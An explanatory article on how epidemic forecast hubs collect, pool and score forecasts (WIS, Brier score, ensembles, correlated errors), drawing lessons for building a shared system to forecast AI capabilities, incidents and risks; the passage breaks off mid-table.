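# What pandemic forecast hubs teach about building a shared system for forecasting AI risk

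## What is a forecast hub?

A forecast hub is a shared repository that collects forecasts from many teams in one format, pools them, publishes them and scores them against what happened. Epidemiologists built the best-known hubs, first for influenza and then for COVID-19. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) still runs one for flu. In one week of February 2026, 29 modelling groups contributed 37 forecasts, according to CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026). The pooled forecast was that hospitals would report between 4,100 and 24,000 new flu admissions in the week ending February 28. The range is wide, but a hospital planner can prepare for the top of it, and anyone could check whether the reported number fell within it once the data came in.

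People forecast epidemics long before there were hubs, but it was very hard to tell whose forecasts were any good. According to the developers of hubverse, a set of shared tools for running hubs, most forecasting models of the early 2010s were published months or years after the events they covered. Groups also forecast different things, such as weekly cases or the date of the peak, and each chose its own measure of error. A hub requires every group to answer the same question by the same deadline and submit its forecasts in the same file format.

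### One forecast, from question to score

In October 2020, a team sent the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub a forecast of COVID-19 deaths in California. Before any team could start, the hub had to define its target, the exact quantity it wanted forecasts of. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022) defines weekly deaths as the cumulative count on one Saturday minus the cumulative count on the Saturday before. The counts came from a public Johns Hopkins University dataset, which served as the hub's target data, the observed values against which it scores forecasts. A September death that the state reported on October 14 would normally count towards the week ending October 17, so the teams had to predict when deaths would be reported as well as how many would occur.

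For that week, teams had from Tuesday, October 6 to Monday, October 12 to submit a "1 week ahead" forecast. A submission period like this is called a round, and how far ahead a forecast reaches is called its horizon. The same file could include death forecasts at horizons of up to 20 weeks.

The team then ran its model and wrote down 23 quantiles, which are values that divide the range of possible outcomes at stated probabilities. If the 0.75 quantile is 400 deaths, the team sees a 75% chance of 400 deaths or fewer. The 0.5 quantile is the median. The other 22 form 11 pairs, each of which bounds a prediction interval. For instance, the 0.25 and 0.75 quantiles bound the 50% interval. The intervals range from a 10% interval close around the median to a 98% interval that should miss the outcome only one time in fifty. Teams chose their own methods. Some simulated the spread of the virus, and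 others fitted statistical or machine-learning models. The hub did not store their code.

Next the team uploaded its file to GitHub, a website where programmers share files and keep every past version. Software checked that the file's date was no more than two days old and that it used the required probability levels. If a file failed these checks, the team had to fix it before it could be added. The hub never excluded a forecast from the dataset for its values, however odd they looked. The upload also put a public time stamp on the file, so no team could later claim to have predicted a wave it had missed.

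The round closed at 6pm on Monday, according to the timetable on the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's website, and by Tuesday morning the hub had published its ensemble, a single forecast that combined the eligible submissions. By the autumn of 2020, each of the ensemble's 23 quantiles was the median of the teams' values for that quantile. For example, the ensemble's 0.75 quantile was the median of all the teams' 0.75 quantiles. The CDC used the ensemble in its public communications.

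Once the Johns Hopkins count for October 17 arrived, analysts could score every file against it. But health departments revise their counts, so someone has to decide which version to use. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored a year and a half of death forecasts against the data available on November 16, 2021. It excluded counts first published in the two weeks before that date, because they might still change.

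### From a flu contest to shared software

In November 2013 the CDC announced a contest to forecast the start, peak, length and intensity of the coming flu season. Nine teams completed it, and a panel of judges scored them on accuracy and on how clearly they explained their methods (Biggerstaff, Alper and colleagues, 2016, *Results from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's … Influenza Season Challenge*). The contest became an annual exercise called FluSight. By the 2015–16 season eleven teams were sending weekly probabilistic forecasts, which McGowan and colleagues (2019) averaged into an ensemble in *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016*. In April 2020 the CDC and a University of Massachusetts Amherst laboratory that had worked on FluSight launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. For the first month the hub's staff downloaded forecasts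 from the web and converted them to a common format themselves. By May 2022 the hub held 92 million predictions from 110 models. A European hub covering 32 countries followed in March 2021, funded by the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023, *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*). People who had run these hubs then built shared software for them, called hubverse, which dates from 2022. In *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse*, Kerr, Borchering and colleagues (2025) count nearly two dozen hubs that use it, including FluSight, and think the COVID-19 hub could have opened sooner had the software existed.

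### How a hub scores a forecast

The simplest thing to score is a yes-or-no event. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

$$\text{Brier score} = (p - o)^2$$

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance of happening. Reporting 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, for an expected score of 0.21. Reporting 100% scores either 0 or 1, for an expected score of 0.30, and reporting 50% scores 0.25 either way. The honest report has the best expected score because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe.

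Until its 2018–19 season, FluSight scored teams with a logarithmic measure that gave credit for probability placed on or near the outcome. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, point out that this measure was improper, meaning that a team could sometimes expect a better score from a forecast it did not believe.

Deaths and admissions are counts, so the COVID-19 hub needed a proper score for medians and intervals. The building block is the interval score. Take an interval from *l* to *u* that should contain the outcome *y* with probability 1 − α, so that α is 0.5 for a 50% interval. Then

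$$IS_\alpha = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l - y,\ 0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y - u,\ 0)$$

The first term is the width of the interval, so a wider interval scores worse. The other two terms are penalties for an outcome that falls below or above the interval. The penalty for each unit by which the outcome misses is 4 points for a 50% interval and 100 points for a 98% interval, because a miss should count heavily against a team that claims near-certainty.

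The weighted interval score (WIS) combines the error of the median *m* with the interval scores of all *K* intervals:

$$WIS = \frac{1}{K + \frac{1}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{2}\,|y - m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,IS_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

Lower scores are better. The score is in the units of the target, deaths or admissions. If a forecast gives only a median, the score is the absolute difference between that median and the observed value.

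Suppose two teams both give a median of 100 and a single 50% interval, one from 80 to 120 and the other from 60 to 140. If the outcome is 140, both medians are off by 40. The narrow interval has a width of 40 and misses by 20, so its interval score is 40 + 4 × 20 = 120, and that team's WIS is (½ × 40 + ¼ × 120) ÷ 1.5, or 33.3. The wide interval just includes the outcome, so its interval score is its width of 80, and that team's WIS is (½ × 40 + ¼ × 80) ÷ 1.5, or 26.7.

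| Outcome | WIS, interval 80 to 120 | WIS, interval 60 to 140 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| 140 | 33.3 | 26.7 |

The two forecasts score the same when the outcome is 70 or 130. The narrow interval scores better between those values and worse outside them.

A team can't improve its expected score by reporting an interval it doesn't believe. Raising the upper end of a 50% interval by one unit always adds one point to the penalty for width, but removes four points if the outcome lies above the interval. Raising it therefore helps only while the team sees more than a one-in-four chance of such an outcome. The best upper end has exactly a quarter of the probability above it, which makes it the 0.75 quantile the hub asked for.

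The logarithmic score is a defensible alternative to WIS. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190, far higher than either forecast suggested. The first is centred on about 60 with a broad spread, the second on about 80 with a narrower one. The logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the exact outcome, favours the first. WIS favours the second, 87.8 to 103.9 (lower is better), because its quantiles lay closer to the truth. If the count were hospital beds, a manager planning for the 95% quantile would have prepared 128 beds using the second forecast and 118 using the first, both far too few. Bracher and colleagues prefer WIS for COVID-19, but concede that the logarithmic score may suit cases where a single badly misguided forecast could do great harm. A hub concerned with catastrophes would therefore have to consider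 the logarithmic score seriously.

A WIS means little on its own, because an error of 30 deaths a week would be good for California in a bad winter but very poor for Vermont. So hubs also score a baseline, a deliberately simple forecast that any useful forecast should beat. The COVID-19 hub's baseline used the latest weekly count as its median for every future week and based its intervals on past week-to-week changes. In sample flu data from Kerr and colleagues, the baseline's median for one location was 51 admissions in a week when hospitals reported 79. A forecast of no change is too low whenever an outbreak is growing.

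Relative WIS compares a model's WIS with that of the baseline, which repeats last week's number. A value of 0.8 means 20% less error than the baseline, and a value above 1 means more error. The comparison has to allow for missing forecasts, because a team that forecast only small states in quiet weeks would otherwise score misleadingly well. Sherratt and colleagues take each pair of models, keep only the targets that both covered, and divide one model's average score by the other's. They then take the geometric mean of each model's ratios and divide it by the baseline's geometric mean. If every team had forecast every target, the result would equal the model's average WIS divided by the baseline's. Relative WIS still depends on the hub's choice of baseline, and they acknowledge that the right one for epidemics is not obvious.

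Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About half of a model's 50% intervals should contain the outcome, and so should about 95% of its 95% intervals. A model whose 95% intervals contain the outcome only 70% of the time is overconfident. Five forecasts are too few to judge calibration. A forecaster who gives the same broad historical range every week may be perfectly calibrated but unhelpful, which is partly why WIS penalizes wide intervals.

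### Forecasts, nowcasts and scenario projections

All these scores need an outcome to compare with, and not every kind of prediction gets one. A forecast is an unconditional prediction of what will happen. A nowcast estimates a current or recent quantity whose reports arrive late, such as last week's admissions before every hospital has reported. FluSight's 2023–24 rules allowed both in one file. Teams submitted on a Wednesday and could give numbers for the week that had ended the previous Saturday, for the current week and for each of the three weeks after it. A hub can score both nowcasts and forecasts once the final data are in.

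A scenario projection is an estimate of what would happen if stated assumptions held, for instance if a given share of older people took a booster vaccine. American modellers ran a separate COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for these projections, and Kerr and colleagues credit them with helping to support the decision to offer vaccines to children aged 5 to 11. Projections are hard to score because their assumptions almost never hold in full. When one misses, the outcome alone doesn't show whether the model or the assumptions were wrong. The distinction between forecasts and projections is also less clear in practice. The COVID-19 forecast hub asked for unconditional forecasts, but Cramer and colleagues found that most individual models relied on stated or unstated assumptions about how policy and behaviour would develop.

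### Forecasting AI risk

Forecasting AI risk means putting probabilities on what AI systems will be able to do and what harm they will cause. Some questions concern capabilities, such as the best score any system will reach on a named test by a given date. Others concern AI incidents, in which the development or use of an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Several public databases record incidents, but they define them differently. A third kind of question concerns severe harms that are very rare or have never happened, such as an epidemic that someone engineers with an AI system's help, or a system that its developers can no longer control. Test scores and quarterly incident counts would fit the hubs' format of medians and intervals. A yes-or-no question about a catastrophe before 2035 would instead be scored with the Brier score, and forecasters may wait years for the answer.

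Several organisations already make or collect such forecasts. Metaculus, a forecasting website, puts questions to the public and pools the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute polls experts and superforecasters, people whose forecasts in past tournaments were unusually accurate. The company Good Judgment sells superforecasters' estimates. Epoch AI and METR, two research groups that measure AI progress, project trends from their own data. The AI Futures Project publishes detailed scenarios and estimates of when particular capabilities will arrive, and AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about their expectations. People also trade on AI questions at the prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold. These organisations mostly choose their own questions and their own ways of scoring forecasts, much as flu forecasters did before 2013.

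## Did pooled forecasts beat single models during the pandemic?

Pooled forecasts of COVID-19 deaths were much more accurate than most single models and very slightly more accurate than the best one. Pooled forecasts of cases also beat most single models, but they were least reliable when cases were rising or falling fast, and the CDC stopped publishing them in December 2021.

Whether pooling worked therefore depends on the comparison. The easiest comparison is with a typical model, which is roughly what a health department gets if it picks a team without knowing which teams are good. Beating the best model is much harder, although nobody can identify that model until the outcomes are known. A forecast that is more accurate than all the others can still be too inaccurate to act on.

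### Against a typical model

Cramer and colleagues scored the US hub's death forecasts over 79 weeks, from late April 2020 to late October 2021. The forecasts covered 55 locations: the 50 states, the District of Columbia, three territories and the whole country. To qualify, a model needed complete forecasts for one to four weeks ahead, for at least 25 locations, in at least 47 of the 79 weeks. The ensemble, the baseline and 26 other models qualified, with about 556,000 predictions in total.

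Across the 50 states, the ensemble's relative WIS was 0.61, meaning 39% less error than a baseline that repeated last week's number. The median for the 26 other models was about 0.89. An official who chose one of those 26 at random would have had about a one-in-three chance of picking one of the nine that did no better than the baseline.

| Forecast of US deaths | Relative WIS | Outcomes inside the 50% interval | Outcomes inside the 95% interval |
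|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 53% | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes (best single model) | 0.63 | 56% | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm (second best) | 0.64 | 47% | 86% |
| CU-select (14th of 26) | 0.92 | 43% | 72% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 51% | 88% |
| UCLA-SuEIR (24th of 26) | 1.37 | 9% | 31% |

Most of the models were overconfident. Three, including UCLA-SuEIR, gave 95% intervals that contained the outcome only about a third of the time. The ensemble was slightly overconfident at the 95% level, but it was the only model to come within five percentage points of the right coverage at both levels. It was also the only one to beat the baseline in every location, with a relative WIS ranging from 0.4 in New York, New Jersey and Indiana to 0.9 in Vermont, Guam and the Virgin Islands.

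The individual models were weaker in Europe. Sherratt and colleagues evaluated a year of forecasts for 32 countries, from March 2021 to March 2022, and gave each of 29 models a separate score for every country, target and horizon it covered. The ensemble beat 83% of the 886 scores for cases and 91% of the 763 scores for deaths. These are percentages of scores, so a model that covered thirty countries counts far more than a model that covered one. The median relative WIS was 0.71 for the ensemble and 1.04 for the other models, so the other models typically did slightly worse than the baseline. Beating 91% of the scores is less impressive against models this weak, but it shows how badly a government could have done by relying on one team.

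The same pattern holds for other respiratory illnesses. In 2023, the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control launched the RespiCast hub to forecast flu-like illness and acute respiratory infections in 26 countries. According to *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2026), the hub's ensemble beat both the baseline and the individual models in most countries and forecasting rounds over two winters. The ensemble's prediction intervals were somewhat too narrow, and its advantage shrank in some weeks, probably in part because fewer teams had submitted forecasts.

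The longest record comes from FluSight. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten flu seasons between 2014–15 and 2024–25. Teams forecast flu-like illness in the first six seasons and hospital admissions in the last four, and the review scores the two differently. The CDC's ensemble was among the top forecasts every year. No type of model was consistently best, whether statistical, mechanistic (built on how infection spreads) or based on machine learning.

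Australia had four forecasting teams, far fewer than these other hubs. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* (Moss, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated about 100,000 predictions of daily cases in the country's eight states and territories. The predictions were made between July 2020 and December 2022 and reached up to 28 days ahead. The teams worked under a government contract, and on average three of them contributed to each ensemble. The evaluation used the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome. As with WIS, lower scores are better.

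On days with at least one reported case, the Australian ensemble ranked first or second among four forecasts (its own and those of three models) 66.7% of the time. It ranked in the top three 98.7% of the time, so it almost never came last. A forecast ranked at random would come first or second 50% of the time and in the top three 75% of the time.

The ranking also leaves out days with no reported cases, which made up nearly half of all observations because Australia kept the virus out for long periods. On those days, the mechanistic models scored far better than the ensemble. Pooling the three models was a good idea during an outbreak, but at other times an official would have done better with a model that could assign a high probability to zero cases.

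### Against the best model

For US deaths, the ensemble scored 0.61 and UMass-MechBayes 0.63, which means the ensemble had about 3% less error. That difference is too small to establish that one was better. Errors in neighbouring states and successive weeks tend to be correlated, and Cramer and colleagues warn that this makes rigorous comparisons between models difficult. Someone who had relied on UMass-MechBayes from the start would have had forecasts almost as accurate as the ensemble's, but in April 2020 no model had a record of forecasting COVID-19 that could have justified that choice.

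The rankings also changed over time. Cramer and colleagues divided the period into four phases and found a different order in each. Only the ensemble and UMass-MechBayes were in the top three in three of the four. It was even harder to guess which model would be best for any single prediction, because every model was sometimes the most accurate. Ensembles produce few outstanding forecasts but also very few terrible ones. The hub's ensemble ranked first least often, but it was the only model to rank in the top half more than 75% of the time.

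The ensemble could still do badly in a particular week. Its worst week for four-week-ahead death forecasts was in early December 2020, when deaths were climbing towards the winter peak. That week, 15 of the 26 other models that covered the same locations beat it. In its worst week for one-week-ahead forecasts, in mid-January 2021, nine other models beat it.

In Europe, the ensemble compared better with individual models for deaths than for cases. Its two-week-ahead forecasts beat those of every individual model in 26 of the 32 countries for deaths but in only 12 for cases. Sherratt and colleagues report that across all four horizons, it beat every model in eight countries for deaths and three for cases.

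An ensemble described as "among the top" may still have lost to several models, as happened with forecasts of flu admissions. According to a summary of *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* by the company Signature Science, only six of 23 models beat the baseline in the first season, and the ensemble came second. In the next season, 12 of 18 beat the baseline and the ensemble came fifth. It was a safe choice in both seasons, but several teams' forecasts would have served the CDC slightly better in the second. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* rated the ensemble one of the most robust forecasts for the following season, but did not call it the best.

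Single models matched or beat the pool elsewhere too. In the US military's forecasting challenge for 2022–23, according to *Predicting COVID-19 and Respiratory Illness*, a machine-learning model did best on COVID-19 cases in the military health system, and a simple statistical model did best on civilian cases. Both scored about the same as the best ensemble, though ensembles were generally more accurate than most models. In Australia, a statistical model from Monash University tied with the ensemble on a typical day with cases. The other three models were typically 7% to 19% worse than the ensemble.

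The US hub's ensemble lost most clearly on case forecasts, where an entry called LNQ-ens1, itself a combination of three machine-learning models, beat it on most measures. But LNQ-ens1 covered only about two-thirds of the period, and its team stopped submitting in June 2021, just before the Delta variant became dominant. One of Australia's four teams also dropped out in March 2022 because it was short of staff. A government that relies on the best model needs that team to keep submitting, whereas a hub can lose a team and still publish a forecast on schedule.

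Hines and colleagues found that teams with more years in FluSight tended to be more accurate, and the link was statistically significant in four seasons. Practice may explain this, or weak teams may have given up sooner. But Moss and colleagues found that a model's recent rank did not predict its next rank well. Since officials would have had trouble picking the best models in advance, it is reasonable to trust an ensemble by default, even if a few models turn out to have beaten it.

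### How far ahead could the death forecasts see?

The US death forecasts had about 76% more error four weeks ahead than one week ahead. But the models were more useful at the longer horizon, because the baseline's error grew even faster. The baseline's average WIS rose from 35.8 deaths at one week to 70.1 at four, while the best model's at each horizon rose only from 24.9 to 39.9. Eleven models beat the baseline at one week and 19 did at four.

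Coroneo, Iacone and colleagues (2022) found similar results in a separate analysis, which used formal statistical tests to compare the death forecasts the CDC collected with a simple time-series model. No team beat the simple model one week ahead. Deaths usually change little from one week to the next, so a sophisticated model has little to add at that range. Some teams did beat the simple model three and four weeks ahead, and the ensemble was among the best performers.

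Few teams forecast much more than a month ahead. The two that forecast deaths 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states had 2.9 to 4 times as much error at that range as at one week. Their biggest problem was that they underestimated the chance of another rise, a serious fault in a long-range forecast because planners mainly want to know whether another wave might come.

Even within four weeks, the forecasts were least accurate around the times when deaths started to rise or fall. In a separate analysis of severe waves in selected states, Cramer and colleagues found that models generally predicted too few deaths as a wave grew and too many as it declined. In North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. In Louisiana and Michigan they contained it at least 95% of the time, but only because they were very wide. A hospital could have used the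 death forecasts as a guide to the next few weeks, as long as it did not rely on them to predict the next wave.

### Why the CDC stopped publishing case forecasts

Case forecasts should have been more useful than death forecasts. People usually test positive well before they die, so reliable case forecasts would give officials more time to respond. The US hub began collecting them in July 2020, for every state and all 3,143 counties, and the CDC first posted the ensemble's case forecasts on August 6.

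*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million of these forecasts, which teams made up to four weeks ahead between July 2020 and December 2021. Only seven of 22 models beat the baseline at state level. The hub's ensemble was one of the seven, and it did at least as well as the baseline in every state. However, beating a simple rule like the baseline is not a sufficient test of the case ensemble.

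In November 2020, as the first winter wave began, the pooled forecast's 95% intervals contained the reported count less than half the time, even one week ahead. Coverage fell below 50% again as the Delta and Omicron waves grew.

The forecasts often got the direction wrong too. Lopez and colleagues classed a forecast as "increasing" if it gave at least a 75% chance that cases would rise above the latest count. Such forecasts were most common when cases were at their peak, too late to be of much use. During real increases, most forecasts did not confidently predict a rise. The baseline outscored most teams while cases were rising or falling because it had a wider range of uncertainty around its flat forecast.

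Late reporting and later revisions to states' case counts might have explained some of this. Lopez and colleagues repeated their analysis without the weeks in which counts had changed, and then without the weeks with suspicious jumps, and found much the same results.

Cases were also difficult to forecast outside the US. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* reports a preregistered study in which most models struggled to beat the baseline on cases in autumn 2020, when governments were changing restrictions quickly, but did much better between January and April 2021. Over both periods combined, the case ensemble failed to beat the baseline three and four weeks ahead. The death ensemble clearly beat it. Across Sherratt and colleagues' 32 countries, the ensemble's typical relative WIS for cases rose from 0.62 at one week to 0.90 at four, leaving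 little advantage over the baseline. For deaths, it rose only from 0.69 to 0.76.

Deaths were easier to forecast than cases, mainly because forecasters could use the previous week's cases to estimate the deaths that would follow. They had no comparable early signal for cases. Sherratt and colleagues add that one infection typically leads to the next in under a week. A case forecast more than two weeks ahead therefore depends on infections that have not happened yet, and on how people and governments will behave in the meantime. Averaging the models could not supply information that none of them had. Death counts also changed more smoothly and needed fewer corrections than case counts.

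Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues (2021), who helped to run the US hub, announced that from September 2021 its official ensemble would leave out case forecasts for two to four weeks ahead and hospital admission forecasts for 15 to 28 days ahead. Both had repeatedly gone wrong for long stretches during large waves. The ensemble kept death forecasts, which had been reliable at every horizon.

The CDC posted its last set of case forecasts in December 2021, after Omicron arrived. In that set, the ensemble had its worst WIS of the entire period at national, state and county level, and in most places the reported cases fell outside the 95% interval at every horizon. Lopez and colleagues, several of whom worked at the CDC, attribute the decision to stop posting case forecasts to the repeated periods of low coverage.

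The halt was the right decision, but it came late. The hub's routine checks had shown the same failure in November 2020, more than a year earlier, yet the CDC kept publishing through the winter wave and Delta. A rule agreed beforehand, such as suspending a target after a set number of weeks below a stated coverage, might have led to an earlier halt. Still, the checks gave the organisers public evidence for dropping one target and keeping another.

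### When a flawed forecast was still useful

Australia's forecasts also failed during Omicron. As the first Omicron variant, BA.1, spread in early 2022, the ensemble first predicted too few cases and then too many, and its intervals were too narrow. The forecasters predicted peaks about two weeks later than they occurred. Moss and colleagues partly blame the mechanistic models, which overestimated vaccine protection and did not account for the fall in contact over the school holidays or rapid changes in testing. Two teams tried to correct their assumptions about immunity and testing, but when they refitted their models, other estimates shifted to compensate and the forecasts barely changed.

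Governments could still use the forecast. So many workers were off sick that food supplies were running short, and officials mainly wanted to know whether the wave would last for weeks or months. The ensemble correctly pointed to weeks, but a score based on daily case counts puts little weight on getting the duration right.

Officials could also ask for the probability of an event that a decision depended on. In September 2020 the state of Victoria announced that it would ease restrictions once its 14-day average of cases fell below set thresholds. Each team had submitted 2,000 simulated paths of future cases, so the forecasters could estimate the probability of meeting a threshold by each date as the share of paths that did so. They could not have done this with the US hub's quantiles, because separate intervals for each week do not show how one week's count relates to the next.

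The most impressive Australian forecast came in June 2022. Cases were falling everywhere, and the ensemble predicted that they would keep falling. On June 16 the teams received genetic data from New South Wales that let them estimate how much faster a new variant, BA.5, was spreading than its predecessors. They added this estimate to their mechanistic models, and the next forecasts showed cases rising in every state and territory. Cases began to climb later that month and peaked in July. The new data let the forecasters catch the turn before it appeared in the case counts, which better pooling of the old forecasts would not have done.

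Judging forecasts by their usefulness gives forecasters a hard-to-check excuse for misses. If a government tightens restrictions in response to an alarming forecast, cases may stay low as a result. Moss and colleagues therefore counted some misses as successes when the gap between forecast and outcome was consistent with the likely effect of a new policy. That is reasonable, but a hub that does this should say beforehand which policies would count and roughly how large their effect would be.

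### Human judgement

People made important choices throughout the forecasting. Each week, the LNQ-ens1 team set the weights of its component models by hand after looking at how they had done the week before. Lopez and colleagues could not tell whether the team's success came from the hand weighting, its data or one of its models. Several other combined models did worse.

In Australia, the whole group reviewed the forecasts every week and decided which versions of each model to include. They left out a version if it had been badly biased in recent weeks, reacted too strongly to incomplete data, or produced output that looked implausible. The Australian result is therefore evidence for models combined with expert review. Nobody ran the same ensemble without the review, so we can't tell how much the experts added.

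People can also forecast directly, without a model. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* evaluated forecasts submitted to the European hub on 13 Mondays between May 24 and August 16, 2021. They covered cases and deaths up to four weeks ahead and used the same format as the models' forecasts, so a person's judgement can be scored against a model on the same questions. This matters for AI, where many forecasts are the estimates of experts or superforecasters. Thirteen rounds in one summer are too few to show which is better in general. A fair comparison would need to cover several waves, including at least one that the models failed to predict.

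## Why does pooling help, and when does it stop helping?

Pooling helps because forecasters make different mistakes, and some of those mistakes cancel out when a hub combines the forecasts. If one team predicts 40 deaths too many and another predicts 40 too few, their average is exactly right, but if both predict 40 too many, the average is also 40 too high. The gain from pooling therefore depends heavily on how often the teams are wrong in the same direction. Once a hub has a few teams, this matters much more than the number of teams.

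### The error of an average

Suppose *N* teams forecast the same number and a hub takes the plain average. Each team's error has two parts. The first is a bias *b* that all the teams share, for example because they all overestimate how well a vaccine works. The second can differ from team to team. It averages zero over many forecasts and has variance (average squared size) *s*². The correlation *r* between different teams' individual errors ranges from 0, when they are unrelated, to 1, when they are identical.

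Averaging does nothing to the bias, because every forecast contains it. The rest of the error has a variance equal to the sum of *N* variances of *s*² and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of *rs*², divided by *N*²:

$$\frac{Ns^2 + N(N-1)rs^2}{N^2} = s^2\left[r + \frac{1-r}{N}\right]$$

Adding the squared bias gives the expected squared error of the average:

$$b^2 + s^2\left[r + \frac{1-r}{N}\right]$$

Only the term (1 − *r*)/*N* shrinks as more teams join. The table sets *s*² to 1, so a single unbiased forecast has an expected squared error of 1.

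| Number of forecasts | *r* = 0.2, no bias | *r* = 0.6, no bias | *r* = 0.6, bias of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

Four forecasts with a correlation of 0.2 are better than any number with a correlation of 0.6. A shared bias of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the squared error in every row of the last column, and adding more teams doesn't remove it.

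COVID-19 case forecasts shared an error of this kind. Most models extended the recent trend, so they kept predicting growth when a wave peaked. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) tested several ways of combining the US hub's forecasts and found that all of them tended to overshoot at peaks. People who forecast AI progress from the same few published trends could similarly share a bias.

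### How many forecasts are enough?

Averaging *N* forecasts removes a share 1 − 1/*N* of the error that averaging could ever remove. Four forecasts remove three-quarters of it and twenty remove 95%, however correlated the forecasts are. When the correlation is high, averaging can remove less error in total, but the first few forecasts still provide most of the gain.

Real hubs show a similar pattern. *Optimizing Disease Outbreak Forecast Ensembles* (Fox, Kim and colleagues, 2024) took past forecasts of flu and COVID-19 from American hubs and built an ensemble from every possible combination of the models that submitted regularly. Every ensemble of more than three models beat the baseline. For flu admissions, going from four models to seven improved the average score by only 2%. With a correlation of 0.6, the formula implies a similar gain, a fall of about 3% in the typical error (the square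 root of the expected squared error).

The larger ensembles also performed more predictably. Going from four flu models to seven narrowed the spread of scores across different combinations of models by 56.5%. An organiser can't tell in advance whether a set of four models is unusually good or bad. With seven, the ensemble's score depends much less on which models happen to have joined.

Fox and colleagues recommend pooling at least four validated models. In *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) ran a similar analysis on a year of European forecasts for five countries. Most of the improvement came from increasing the number of models from two to four, and they suggest using about four to six. A hub that wants four forecasts every week has to recruit more than four teams, because teams miss weeks and drop out. CDC has had this difficulty with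 respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of winter lung infections. CDC shows a pooled RSV forecast even when only two models are available, and warns in *RSV Ensemble Forecasts* that single models can outperform such small ensembles.

### How alike were the COVID-19 models?

Dudley and Eisenberg (2026), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, measured how strongly the errors of models in the US hub were correlated. They took case forecasts from July 2020 to December 2022, subtracted the reported counts, and calculated the correlation for each pair of models with at least a year in common. The average correlation was about 0.60. When they sorted the models into three groups by similarity, the average within groups was 0.82, and with four groups it was 0.91.

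Sorting models by similarity necessarily raises the correlation within groups, so the 0.60 is more informative. However, even with looser entry rules that admitted 58 models and with 20 groups allowed, one group still contained 14 models with an average correlation of 0.86. An ensemble that treated those 14 as independent would have counted much the same forecast 14 times.

Dudley and Eisenberg blame shared data and shared incentives. Nearly all the teams relied on reported cases, hospital admissions and deaths, and only a few added data on travel, wastewater or internet searches. Each team also tuned its model to minimise its own error, and nobody rewarded teams for differing from one another.

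To show how much this reduces accuracy, Dudley and Eisenberg imagine 28 unbiased models with unrelated errors, each with 95% of the baseline's error. The average of these models would have about 18% of the baseline's error. Dudley and Eisenberg calculate only 3% because they divide the absolute error by 28. Averaging divides the squared error by 28, so the absolute error falls by the square root of 28, or about 5.3. The actual ensemble of death forecasts had 66% of the baseline's error on the same measure, which is still far above 18%, so the correction doesn't change their conclusion.

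The formula gives a figure close to that 66%. The median model in the death ensemble had 87% of the baseline's error. If 28 such models had no bias and their errors had a correlation of 0.6, their average would have about 68% of the baseline's error. This is only a rough check, since the 0.6 comes from case forecasts and the hub used medians rather than averages. But it suggests that correlated errors are enough to explain why combining dozens of teams' forecasts improved so little on the best team's.

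The evidence that variety helps is less clear than the theory. Becker and colleagues compared European ensembles made of one type of model, such as statistical models only, with ensembles that mixed types. The mixed ensembles were not clearly better, and ensembles did not do better when their members' predictions were further apart.

One reason may be that these are poor measures of useful variety. A statistical model and a mechanistic one can make the same mistake if both rely on last week's cases, and a forecast can be far from the others because it is bad. Becker and colleagues also had few single-type ensembles to compare, and their pool contained no near-duplicates, the case where the theory predicts the most harm. Their result is a good reason not to recruit teams by type of model, but it doesn't show that a hub can safely ignore correlated errors.

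### Averaging quantiles or averaging probabilities

So far each forecast has been a single number, but hubs combine whole distributions, which they can do in two ways. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* (Shandross, Howerton and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both with two bell-shaped forecasts. Model A is centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and Model B on 120 with a standard deviation of 5.

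Quantile averaging, also called Vincent averaging, averages the models' values at each probability level. Model A's 0.975 quantile is about 119.6 and Model B's is about 129.8, so the ensemble's is 124.7. The linear opinion pool instead averages the probabilities that the models assign to a given value or range. Model A assigns an 84% chance to 110 or fewer and Model B assigns 2%, so the pool assigns 43%.

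| Forecast | Mean | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 10 | 80 to 120 |
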